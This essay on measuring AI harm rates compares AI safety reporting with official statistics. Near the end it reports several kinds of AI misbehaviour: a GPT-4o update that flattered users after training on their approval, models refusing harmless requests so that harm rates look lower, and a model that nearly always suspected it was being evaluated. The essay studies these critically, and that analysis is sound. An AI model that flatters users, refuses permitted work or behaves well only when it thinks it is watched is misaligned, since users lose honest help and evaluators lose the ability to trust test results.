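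The new rule is looser in some cases and stricter in others. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable, while detailed instructions are a violation even if the request looks innocent, so nobody could predict from the wording alone whether the harm rate would rise or fall. The label on the answer about safer injection could also change, because graders would now have to decide whether the practical detail makes harm easier or less likely.

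OpenAI graded the old and new models by the same standard. It used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each, and found that GPT-5's reasoning model scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for ambiguous prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5, because OpenAI had trained it to follow the new approach and o3 to follow the old one.

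Two further checks reduce that worry. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, and their safety scores were 0.90 for GPT-5 and 0.85 for o3. A grader that also worked without the policy rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers about biology as moderate or high in severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These results are good reasons to think that GPT-5 was safer by standards other than OpenAI's own policy. Linking its harm rates to those from before the change would still require scoring the same responses under both policies.

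### A risk that left the list

A company can also revise a measure by dropping part of it. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks its models' most dangerous abilities, included persuasion in December 2023. OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. By then, recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

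OpenAI announced that it had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, among other criteria. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet these criteria, and said it would address it through usage rules, misuse investigations and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

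The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion could easily be impossible to undo or stop once it has started. The objection to the criterion is fair, but ending the ratings would have hurt comparability even if the criterion were right. The last published rating was "medium", and without further ratings on the same scale, readers can't tell whether the risk has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept counting discouraged workers separately after it took them out of the unemployment rate. OpenAI could likewise have published a persuasion rating outside the framework, since it said it would continue to study persuasion.

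The same revision removed the "low" and "medium" levels for every category, on the grounds that they had not affected the company's decisions in practice. This simplified the framework, but readers can no longer see a model move from "low" to "medium" before it reaches the "high" threshold.

A related risk has since returned under a new name, "harmful manipulation", in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how it meets new rules in California and the EU. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as "exploratory", sets no levels for it, and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Because the new category has a different definition and no scale, it can't continue the old series.

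The 2025 framework came with a change log, which makes revisions much easier to follow. But critics may still think a company has played down some changes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but wrote that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). He objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose.

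Google DeepMind (2025) also dates and numbers the revisions of its framework. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added a new kind of capability level in some domains. Adding a level disrupts comparisons less than removing one if the existing levels keep their definitions, but Google had "sharpened" some of those definitions in September 2025.

### Four rates instead of two

Suppose a company graded 1,000 responses from its model last year and found 4% harmful. This year it extends its rules to cover responses that encourage delusions, and finds 5% of 1,000 responses from its new model harmful. A headline might report that harm has risen by a quarter. Rescoring last year's responses under the new rules would help the company tell how much of the rise comes from the broader definition.

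The company still has last year's responses, so it regrades them under the new rules and gets 8%. Under those rules, harm fell from 8% to 5%.

The company can also continue the old series by grading this year's responses under the old rules, which gives a rate of 3.5%. Halving this year's rate under the new rules, because they doubled last year's rate, gives only 2.5%. The counts show why this estimate is too low.

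| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful under both sets of rules | 40 | 35 |
| Harmful only under the new rules | 40 | 15 |
| Rate under the old rules | 4% | 3.5% |
| Rate under the new rules | 8% | 5% |

The ratio of 2 would hold only if the newly counted harms remained as common as the older ones. They didn't, because the company had trained the new model to stop encouraging delusions. This will often happen because companies tend to add a harm to their rules at about the time they start working to reduce it. Subtracting the 4-point difference instead would have given an even worse estimate of 1%.

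If the two sets of responses are independent random samples, the fall from 8% to 5% has a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall from 4% to 3.5% has a margin of 1.7 points and could easily be due to chance. The company can therefore say that its model encourages delusions less often, but not that the model has become safer in the ways the company was already measuring.

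In this example the new rules only add cases. Many revisions also remove some, as OpenAI's did with general information about crime. If a revision relabeled 30 responses as harmful and another 30 as harmless, the rate would stay the same although 60 labels had changed. The company should therefore count the changes in each direction.

Rescoring takes far less time and money for an AI company than for a statistical agency. When the US survey adopted a new classification of occupations in 1983, recoding all the old records would have taken the agencies too much time and money, and Hamel and Tucker report that comparable figures were possible only for broad groups of jobs. A company can have a judge model regrade thousands of old responses if it has kept them. If the prompts have changed too, it also needs a working copy of the old model.

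### A checklist for revisions

1. Announce the new rules, the reason for them and the starting date before calculating any results. Otherwise readers may suspect that the company chose the rules for the score they gave.
2. Keep the old responses, instructions, judge model and tested model, and record which dated version of the rules each published figure used.
3. Change one thing at a time if possible. The World Bank's 2025 revision changed three at once, and outsiders had to work out which had moved the poverty count. If the rules and the judge model must both change, have the old judge apply the new rules to a sample.
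4. Score the old and new models under both sets of rules, and publish all four rates with their margins of error.
5. If separate teams apply the old and new rules, have them swap.
6. Publish the results for each type of harm, including the number of labels that changed in each direction.
7. Use a conversion factor only when rescoring is impossible, and state which models and period it came from.
8. If a harm leaves the headline rate, continue to report it separately. If that is no longer worth doing, say why and give the last figure.
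9. Correct every affected year when an error comes to light, and put a note on the old reports, since people will go on finding and quoting them.

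## Protecting the measure from those it judges

A company can define harm carefully, revise the definition openly and still publish a misleading harm rate if someone with a stake in the result can interfere with it. Governments have interfered with official statistics by altering figures, influencing methods, withholding results, and dismissing or underfunding the people who produce them. Statisticians have developed rules against each of these, but few apply to AI companies.

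### Argentina's price index

In 2006 inflation in Argentina passed 12% a year despite subsidies and price controls. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports that Graciela Bevacqua, who had directed the index, says she lost her job for refusing orders to manipulate the data.

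Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, independently tested Argentina's official inflation figures. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded every price on the website of the country's largest supermarket each day. Cavallo combined these prices using the official category weights and compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods. Online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year, while the official index rose by 8.38%.

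The same method came close to the official figures in four other countries, including Chile (3.00% online, 3.19% official) and Venezuela (27.43% and 29.38%), which suggests that the gap in Argentina didn't arise just because supermarket websites are a poor guide to inflation. The gap also remained when Cavallo used a second supermarket, only goods under price controls, or INDEC's own basket of basic foods.

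An index that rose by a third of the online rate each day matched the official one closely. Cavallo therefore suspected that someone was changing the total at the end of the calculation, where few employees would see it, instead of altering thousands of individual prices, but left open how the manipulation was done.

The false index also distorted other statistics. INDEC used the cost of basic foods to count people in extreme poverty, and reported a rate of 2.5% in early 2011. Using the online prices, Cavallo estimated 6.69%.

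Argentina's government also tried to stop economists from publishing rival figures. In February 2011 it sent several of them letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they continued. Some of its letters to consultancies cited a law against misleading advertising. Most of the economists gave in. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its price and output data, in a statement printed in Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment*. The Fund lifted the censure after what the Wilson Center calls INDEC's "rebirth".

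The courts have been slower, and nearly two decades after the takeover they are considering time limits rather than the figures. Guillermo Moreno, a former commerce secretary, received a three-year prison sentence for interfering with the statistics. *Un fallo judicial benefició a Guillermo Moreno* (Cappiello, 2026) reported that appeal judges held in July 2026 that the case had lapsed. *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* (Cappiello, 2026) reported that in September the appeal court told a trial court to review whether too much time had passed for the conviction to stand.

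### A new method, postponed

A government can also influence a figure without changing the data. INDEC had planned to publish its first price index with new weights on February 10, 2026. The new weights, from a 2017–18 household spending survey, would have replaced ones from 2004. On February 2 the head of INDEC, Marco Lavagna, resigned. MercoPress (2026) reported that within hours the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the new index until the fall in inflation was "consolidated" and gave no new date.

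Weights affect the inflation rate because prices rise at different speeds. Suppose services go up by 40% in a year and goods by 20%. With the same recorded prices, inflation is 26% if services make up 30% of household spending, and 28% if they make up 40%.

Caputo said the new weights would make virtually no difference. According to Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina shelves inflation revamp after statistics chief quits*, he also argued that changing the method now could make people suspect manipulation, although some estimates suggested the new formula would show higher inflation. He may be right about the weights, and nobody has shown that INDEC altered any prices this time. But the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) points out that the method had been ready for over a year and that INDEC had announced the date months in advance.

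The government weakened its position by tying the date of the change in method to the inflation rate. If the new method starts only once inflation has fallen far enough, the people who decide when that is can't be embarrassed by its figures. The delay also raises more suspicion in Argentina than it would elsewhere. Reuters' *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (2026) quotes an opposition congresswoman who called it "a trick".

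### India's unpublished survey

India's statistics ministry surveyed household spending from July 2017 to June 2018 and expected to release the results in June 2019. In November 2019, after a newspaper obtained the findings, the ministry announced that it would not publish them. Scroll.in's *Consumer expenditure survey withheld because of data quality problems, claims Centre* gives the leaked figures. Average monthly spending per person fell 3.7%, from 1,501 rupees in 2011–12 to 1,446 in 2017–18. Rural spending fell 8.8%.

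The ministry denied that it was hiding bad news. In *Data on consumer spending* (Rajya Sabha, 2019), a minister told the upper house of parliament that the survey's results differed significantly from administrative data, in direction as well as level, and that an expert committee had recommended improving the method. The ministry also doubted that the survey properly captured health and education spending. But Business Standard reported that a committee had approved the survey for release in June, and officials told the newspaper that a sub-committee had found no defect in it.

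The ministry had some grounds for doubt. The Center for Global Development's *The Great Indian Poverty Debate, 2.0* criticizes the government but also calls the leaked numbers "implausibly dire". But a statistical agency can publish a doubtful result with a warning, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did with its unemployment rate for April 2020. If the ministry had done the same, outsiders could have checked its reasons against the data.

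Without official figures after 2011–12, researchers had to estimate poverty from other data. Economists at the World Bank adjusted a private survey and estimated that 10.2% of Indians were in extreme poverty in 2019. Another group, which included India's representative at the International Monetary Fund, used national accounts and food subsidies and estimated 0.8%. The unpublished survey implied that poverty had risen from the 22.5% of 2011–12. People could therefore choose whichever estimate they preferred. Withholding the survey probably damaged the government's own case as well, since even a real fall in poverty was now hard to prove. In March 2025 the ministry was still giving parliament the same reasons for withholding the results (Rajya Sabha, *Surveys conducted by Government*, 2025).

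### The dismissal of a commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth in July and made large downward revisions to its figures for May and June. Hours later, President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said without offering evidence that the numbers were "rigged". According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, career staff compile the figures, and 86 senators had voted to confirm McEntarfer for a four-year term that began in January 2024.

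Revisions are normal because some employers send in their payroll numbers late. Punishing a commissioner for a large revision gives the next commissioner a reason to delay or soften future ones. It can also harm the government, since people may not believe a good number if they suspect the commissioner reported it out of fear or loyalty.

The evidence so far suggests that the staff have not given in. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports no sign of data manipulation since the dismissal. The Bureau has announced job losses in several months. On August 7, 2026, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as commissioner a few hours later.

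Matsumoto is an inflation expert who joined the Bureau in 2015. Trump had first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the Bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans opposed it. Senators voted 51–47 for a group of dozens of nominees that included Matsumoto, so the margin is weak evidence of what they thought of Matsumoto, even though it was much narrower than McEntarfer's. Private economists and a former commissioner welcomed the choice.

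The damage to the Bureau's capacity is clearer than any damage to its honesty. More than a third of its senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026, after mass layoffs and resignations of federal workers, and most of the jobs it has since advertised are entry-level. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the lost expertise will take time to replace. The administration had also disbanded the outside boards that advised the Bureau on its methods. The Bureau now collects fewer consumer prices and has stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because of a 43-day government shutdown, the first gap in the survey's history.

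Not all of this was punishment, since the Bureau had been short of money under both parties and the shutdown affected much of the government. But a lack of money can undermine a statistic whatever the motive. Halving a random sample widens its margin of error by about 40%, so the figures vary more from month to month, and people who already distrust them will find more to suspect.

### The charge of 1961

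The Bureau had faced an accusation of manipulation before. In September 1961 Reader's Digest, then one of the most widely read magazines in the United States, accused it of exaggerating unemployment. The government responded with *Special Report on Unemployment Statistics* (Bowman and Martin, 1961), which explained the concepts behind the figures and corrected popular misconceptions about them. Bowman and Martin observed that questions about the figures often come up when unemployment is high.

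Congress then held hearings, and President John F. Kennedy appointed the Gordon Committee. The committee found no reason to doubt the agencies' objectivity but recommended many improvements, and its advice on definitions led to the stricter rules of 1967. The commissioner, Ewan Clague, stayed in office until 1965.

The comparison with 2025 is slightly unfair, because a magazine has no power to dismiss anyone. But the 1961 review separated the unfounded charge of dishonesty from complaints about the definition, some of which were reasonable, and a dismissal could not have done that. Critics concerned about the definition got a better survey as a result.

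### What each safeguard prevents

The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics, which the UN Statistical Commission adopted in 1994 and the General Assembly endorsed in 2014, are rules based on experience of this kind. Under them, agencies should choose their methods on professional and scientific grounds, publish information about those methods and make results available impartially. Agencies may also comment publicly when someone misuses their figures.

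In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issues more detailed directives. Statistical Policy Directive No. 1 requires statistical agencies to work objectively and free of political influence. Directive No. 3, which covers the main economic indicators, requires agencies to announce release dates in advance and restrict who sees the figures early. It also requires officials elsewhere in the executive branch to wait a set time after the release before commenting.

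| Safeguard | What it prevents | Usual practice for AI safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates fixed in advance | Delaying bad news or hurrying out good news | Results appear when the company launches a model |
| Limits on early access | Pressure to change a result, or spin before others can read it | Managers see results first and use them to decide on the launch |
| Published methods | Unnoticed changes to the definition or the calculation | Companies publish some methods and few full grading rules |
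| Professional control of content | Orders to leave out or reword a finding | The staff who run the tests work for the company that sells the model |
| Outside review | Uncorrected errors, and false accusations that nobody can answer | Some outside testing, by agreement |
| Open data | Results that readers have to take on trust | Most test prompts and nearly all conversations are private |

The rules can fail for ordinary reasons. *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026) reports that a Labor Department inspector general found the Bureau had released inflation and jobs data at improper times in 2024 and needed more safeguards. The rules also can't stop a determined government. India's ministry and INDEC had both announced a release, and McEntarfer had a fixed term, but neither protection prevented government interference.

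They are good at making interference visible. Members of India's parliament could ask why a survey was missing, because the ministry had announced in its annual report when to expect it. If an AI company runs a test and keeps the result to itself, outsiders don't know there is anything to ask about.

Matsumoto's promises to the Senate illustrate professional control. Under them, career staff must approve any change to data or methods, and the Bureau will announce the change in advance, along with the research behind it. Matsumoto also said that the commissioner is the Bureau's only political appointee. This protection depends on career staff being hard to fire, but the administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that statisticians will be among them.

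Limiting early access to results protects official statistics, but it would be a mistake for AI safety tests. A labor minister has no good reason to see the unemployment rate weeks early, whereas an AI company must see its test results before launch so that it can fix the problems they reveal. The company could instead publish a list of its tests before running them, and then account for every test on the list. This would make it harder to leave out bad results, which is one reason medical researchers register their trials in advance.

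### Evidence of selective reporting

An AI company generally writes the definition of harm, pays the raters, chooses the tests and publishes the results. It can therefore make its models look less harmful than they are, and it has a commercial motive to, but neither fact shows that it has done so. Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.1.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking is Broken* that model developers can highlight the tasks on which their models do well, and that benchmark creators can collude with them. They argue that current arrangements allow both, but they do not measure how often either happens.

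The best-documented case of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures popularity by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard permitted private testing, and a company may reasonably try out several versions, but the highest of many scores is partly due to luck.

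The same thing would happen with a harm rate. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each with a true harm rate of 5%, and tests each on a different random set of 1,000 prompts. Chance alone would make the measured rates vary, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten would average about 3.9%. If the company published only that rate, readers would think the model was a fifth safer than it is, even though every response was graded honestly. Testing the chosen version again on new prompts would remove the error.

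Other cases involve reports that were late, missing or incomplete. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI also announced better responses to conversations about suicide without giving the failure rates before and after. The full results may have been good in all three cases, but readers could not check them at the time.

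These examples are closer to the Indian case, in which the producer decided what the public would see. None involves a false number like the one Argentina published. Companies have also changed the number of tasks or repeated runs behind a benchmark score between releases. This makes selection harder to spot, because a reader can't tell a deliberate choice from a rushed one.

### Governments and the list of harms

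Governments also influence AI safety measures, mostly by deciding which harms their own agencies study. In March 2025 Wired reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The agency had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the instructions, and had asked the researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the agency's framework for managing AI risks.

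Britain also narrowed its list in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech.

An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, and both governments did so in documents that critics could read, which is different from falsifying a number. But if official standards no longer mention a harm, companies have less reason to test for it, and its absence from later reports could look like progress. "Ideological bias" needs a definition as much as "harmful" does. Two people with opposite politics may each find a model biased against them, so no one can check whether an instruction to reduce bias has been followed until someone writes down which answers count as biased.

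Politicians should help decide which harms matter, but professionals should decide how to count them. An independent body could keep reporting on any harm that a government drops from its list.

### Outside checks on AI companies

Several organizations already test models they don't sell. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine some models before release under agreements with the companies. The nonprofits METR and Apollo Research also test some unreleased models, mainly for dangerous abilities or deceptive behavior. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis mostly run benchmarks on released models, and MLCommons grades models with its AILuminate benchmark.

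Cavallo collected the supermarket's prices from a public website, so the Argentine government could not interfere. Outsiders can test a released model in a somewhat similar way, by sending it prompts and grading the answers without the developer's help. But they can't see how often ordinary users receive harmful answers, and they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose another next time.

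On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement carries out voluntary commitments that companies signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

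An auditor of this kind, with access to a company's records, could check whether the company published every test it ran, which no outsider can do now. But confirming that a company followed its own procedures does not measure how much harm its models do. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditing has long had this problem, and after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a public board in 2002 to oversee auditors.

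### The case for an independent measuring body

An independent body could define a few headline rates, apply them to every large company's models and publish the results on fixed dates. Buyers could then compare companies, which they can't do reliably when each company uses its own categories, prompts and graders. Honest companies would benefit too, because a company with a low harm rate currently can't prove that it didn't choose the test to suit its model.

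Participation might not have to be compulsory. Euro NCAP has crash-tested new cars since 1997 under a voluntary program, and manufacturers take part because good ratings sell cars. Large customers of AI companies could ask for a rating before they sign a contract. But a company with poor results might still stay out, and its absence would make the industry's average look better than it is.

Wohnig and colleagues propose one design, called PeerBench, and have built a prototype. PeerBench is modeled on supervised exams, and its tests stay secret until a model takes them. Every model runs in the same sealed environment, which logs the model's inputs and outputs. The people who write and review the questions gain or lose reputation according to the quality of their work. Each round, new questions replace some of the old ones, which then become public.

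Before a test, its developers also publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the text of the questions and answers. Changing a single word would produce a different hash. When the developers later reveal some of the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody altered them after seeing the results. Much like announcing a statistic's release date in advance, publishing the hash commits the producer before the outcome is known.

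PeerBench mainly compares what models can do on a test. To estimate how often harm occurs in real use, a measuring body would need a random sample of conversations, which are private. Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI models to label large numbers of conversations, so the body might be able to run its own grader inside a company's systems and take away only the counts. Its staff would still have to read some conversations to estimate the grader's error rates, under confidentiality rules like those that protect census answers. Users might reasonably object, and the body would have to ask for their consent or accept a less representative sample.

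Another objection is that the people who understand these models best work for the companies, which can pay far more than a public agency. The vacancies at the Bureau of Labor Statistics show how easily an agency can lose experienced staff. But much of the work is sampling, writing definitions and estimating errors, which statisticians already know how to do. The body could hire specialists part time for subjects such as virology, as long as they declared who else paid them.

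Security is harder because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain dangerous information. The body could never publish some of its questions, even after retiring them. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that private tests give their owner sole control over access, updates and scoring. For the most dangerous subjects, a second group with security clearance would therefore have to review the questions and the grading. Access to unreleased models creates another opportunity for theft, which is a good reason to run tests on the company's own machines.

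Political capture may be the most serious risk, because politicians would have reason to control a single official harm rate. The 2025 dismissal of the US Commissioner of Labor Statistics shows that a fixed term and a bipartisan confirmation vote may not protect the head of an agency. A body funded by several governments, none of which could appoint or remove its head alone, would be harder to pressure but slower to agree on definitions. Company funding would expose the body to the same pressure unless every company paid a fee that it could not withdraw after a bad result.

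The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws a more radical conclusion from McEntarfer's dismissal, that the federal government should stop producing economic statistics altogether. It argues that private firms already publish payroll, house price and inflation data, and that their profits depend on accuracy. Trump said that Goldman Sachs should fire its chief economist, but he could not do it himself. Cato also argues that a government without statistics would be less tempted to manage the economy.

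The point about dismissal is a good one, but the cases in this section also count against the argument. Argentina's government silenced private economists with fines and threats. Cato praises the Billion Prices Project as a private alternative, but Cavallo's index, which was part of that project, used official weights for its categories. The private survey in India seemed to undercount poor households, so the World Bank's economists had to reweight it to make it comparable with the official series. Private figures are often most useful when there are official figures to compare them with.

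Private organizations already normally produce AI harm data, mainly the companies whose models are being judged. Cato's case for private data relies on competition between firms that lose customers when their data is wrong. But a company that understates its own harm rate may gain customers, at least until someone checks. The argument therefore supports independent private evaluators much more strongly than self-reporting.

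Argentina's official inflation index lost credibility because figures from provinces, economists and a supermarket's website kept differing from it. This suggests a reason not to give a new body a monopoly on measuring harm. If companies, nonprofits and more than one government each publish a harm rate with its definition, anyone who wants to falsify the result has to influence all of them.

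## Limiting distortion when the measure becomes a target

A measure can mislead people even when nobody falsifies it. Once a number affects a hospital's rating or an AI model's release, the people responsible have a reason to improve the number, which may be easier than improving what it is meant to measure.

### What Campbell and Goodhart claimed

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." In Texarkana, for example, companies taught struggling schoolchildren and earned more if the children's test scores rose. An outside evaluator found that the companies were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The scores no longer showed what the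 children knew, and the lessons had suffered too. Campbell still thought such tests could be valuable where teachers aimed at general competence.

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart claimed that any "observed statistical regularity" (a pattern in past data) "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Steele 1999, *What is Goodhart's Law?*). The pattern may be real but depend on the institutions in place at the time. A low harm rate on a test may correlate with safe behavior among models whose developers have never seen the test, but that correlation may disappear once developers train their models to pass it.

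The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and goes further than Goodhart did. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general.

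*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that the law's name covers several distinct failures. Three effects matter most for safety labels. People may shift effort to what the measure counts and neglect the rest, reclassify cases so that fewer count against them, or change their behavior only while someone is watching. An auditor can catch reclassification by rereading old records, but may find nothing wrong in them if a service neglects what the measure doesn't count.

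### Crimes the police did not record

Police forces in England and Wales decide whether a report from the public goes into the statistics as a crime. For years, politicians and senior officers judged forces partly by those statistics. In January 2014, after a parliamentary committee heard evidence of under-recording, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew "National Statistics" status from police-recorded crime figures.

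That November, the police inspectorate published an audit. Inspectors had checked whether the crimes in more than 10,000 reports from the public appeared in police records. They estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offenses. The inspectors also blamed poor supervision and officers' weak knowledge of the rules, so gaming was not the only cause.

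England and Wales also have a survey that asks people about their experience of crime, whether or not they told the police. When police forces began to record violence more fully, their figures rose steeply, but the survey showed no comparable increase. Without the survey, people could easily have mistaken better recording for a rise in violence.

An AI company could reclassify cases by telling its raters to label partial help as harmless, including the practical details in the answer about safer injection.

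### What waiting-time targets achieved

From 2001 the government gave English hospital trusts star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times, and managers of the worst-rated trusts could lose their jobs. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new patients partly by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. An estimated 25 patients lost vision as a result.

Waiting lists were a political target even before the star ratings, and in 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting list records, affecting nearly 6,000 patients. In March 2003, officials measured waits in emergency departments over a single week, and some hospitals brought in extra staff or canceled planned operations for that week.

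Yet long waits really did fall. By 2004 hardly anyone in England waited more than a year for a planned operation, while such waits were still common in Wales, which had no equivalent ratings and sanctions. The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later studied the rule that emergency departments should deal with patients within four hours. Doctors admitted more people to hospital, some perhaps only to meet the deadline, but the economists estimated that the rule shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced their mortality by 14%.

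### Refusing more to look safer

The easiest way to lower a model's harm rate is to make it refuse more requests. A model that refused every request would have a harm rate of zero, but it would also refuse to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a drug.

A harm classifier can't detect over-refusal, because it would correctly label a needless refusal "safe" (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026). Researchers instead send the model harmless prompts that sound dangerous and count the refusals. XSTest, a widely used test, has 250 such prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast (*When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, 2026). One of the harmless prompts asks how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. None of the models tested for *ORFuzz* (2025) refused it.

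The result depends heavily on the prompts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, measured the refusal rates of eight models on five tests of over-refusal:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 8.5% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| XSTest | 13.2% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| PHTest | 25.6% | 5.8% | 14.0% |
| OKTest | 27.0% | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| FalseReject | 58.1% | 31.5% | 40.6% |

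Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite this work to show that one model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58% across tests, and the range is wider with OR-Bench included. Claude refused slightly less often than Llama on XSTest but nearly twice as often on FalseReject, so the choice of test also affects which model looks more cautious.

FalseReject produced the highest rates because Zhang and colleagues built it to provoke refusals. One AI model wrote harmless requests that seemed dangerous and revised them using another model's feedback. The researchers kept a request only if at least one of four other models refused it. Human annotators then chose those that sounded sensitive but had a safe answer, given enough context. Like OpenAI's tests built from hard cases, FalseReject can't show how often models refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. Some of the refusals may also be defensible, because the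 model lacked the necessary context.

Results also depend on what counts as a refusal. Zhang and colleagues distinguish full answers from partial answers, which help but leave out anything unsafe. For Microsoft's Phi-4 models, counting partial answers as successes raised the score by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points.

Some refusals come from a filter rather than the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a harder version of OR-Bench. Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. A user would see 23.6% of the prompts refused, but retraining the model could remove only about a quarter of those refusals.

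### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Companies can distort helpfulness too if they measure it by whether users like an answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas and agreeing with whatever they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI attributed the failure partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. It believed the new signal had weakened its main one, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

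User approval also influenced the decision to launch. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for flattery and launched the update based on the favorable results.

User approval is still useful information, since people often like an answer because it solved their problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the danger of optimizing a measure depends on how the gaps between the measure and the real goal are distributed. If approval always stays close to helpfulness, training for approval will mostly produce helpful answers. But if a few kinds of answer, such as flattery, earn far more approval than they deserve, harder training is more likely to produce them. El-Mhamdi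 and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and extreme gaps make the strong form more likely.

### Training toward a known test

Zhang and colleagues also published training examples made in the same way as their test. They trained one version of Llama 3 8B with these examples and another without them. The version trained with the examples gave at least partial help on 99% of the harmless prompts in the FalseReject test, compared with 57% for the other version. On the harder version of OR-Bench, the figures were 65% and 45%.

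The training prompts were separate from the test prompts, so the model had not learned the test answers in advance, as the students in Texarkana had. The model also remained safe when tested on harmful requests. Still, the gain was twice as large on the test that resembled the training data. Even the gain on OR-Bench may overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because some of FalseReject's prompts were drawn from OR-Bench.

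Models can also recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that one model nearly always considered that it might be in an evaluation. This makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

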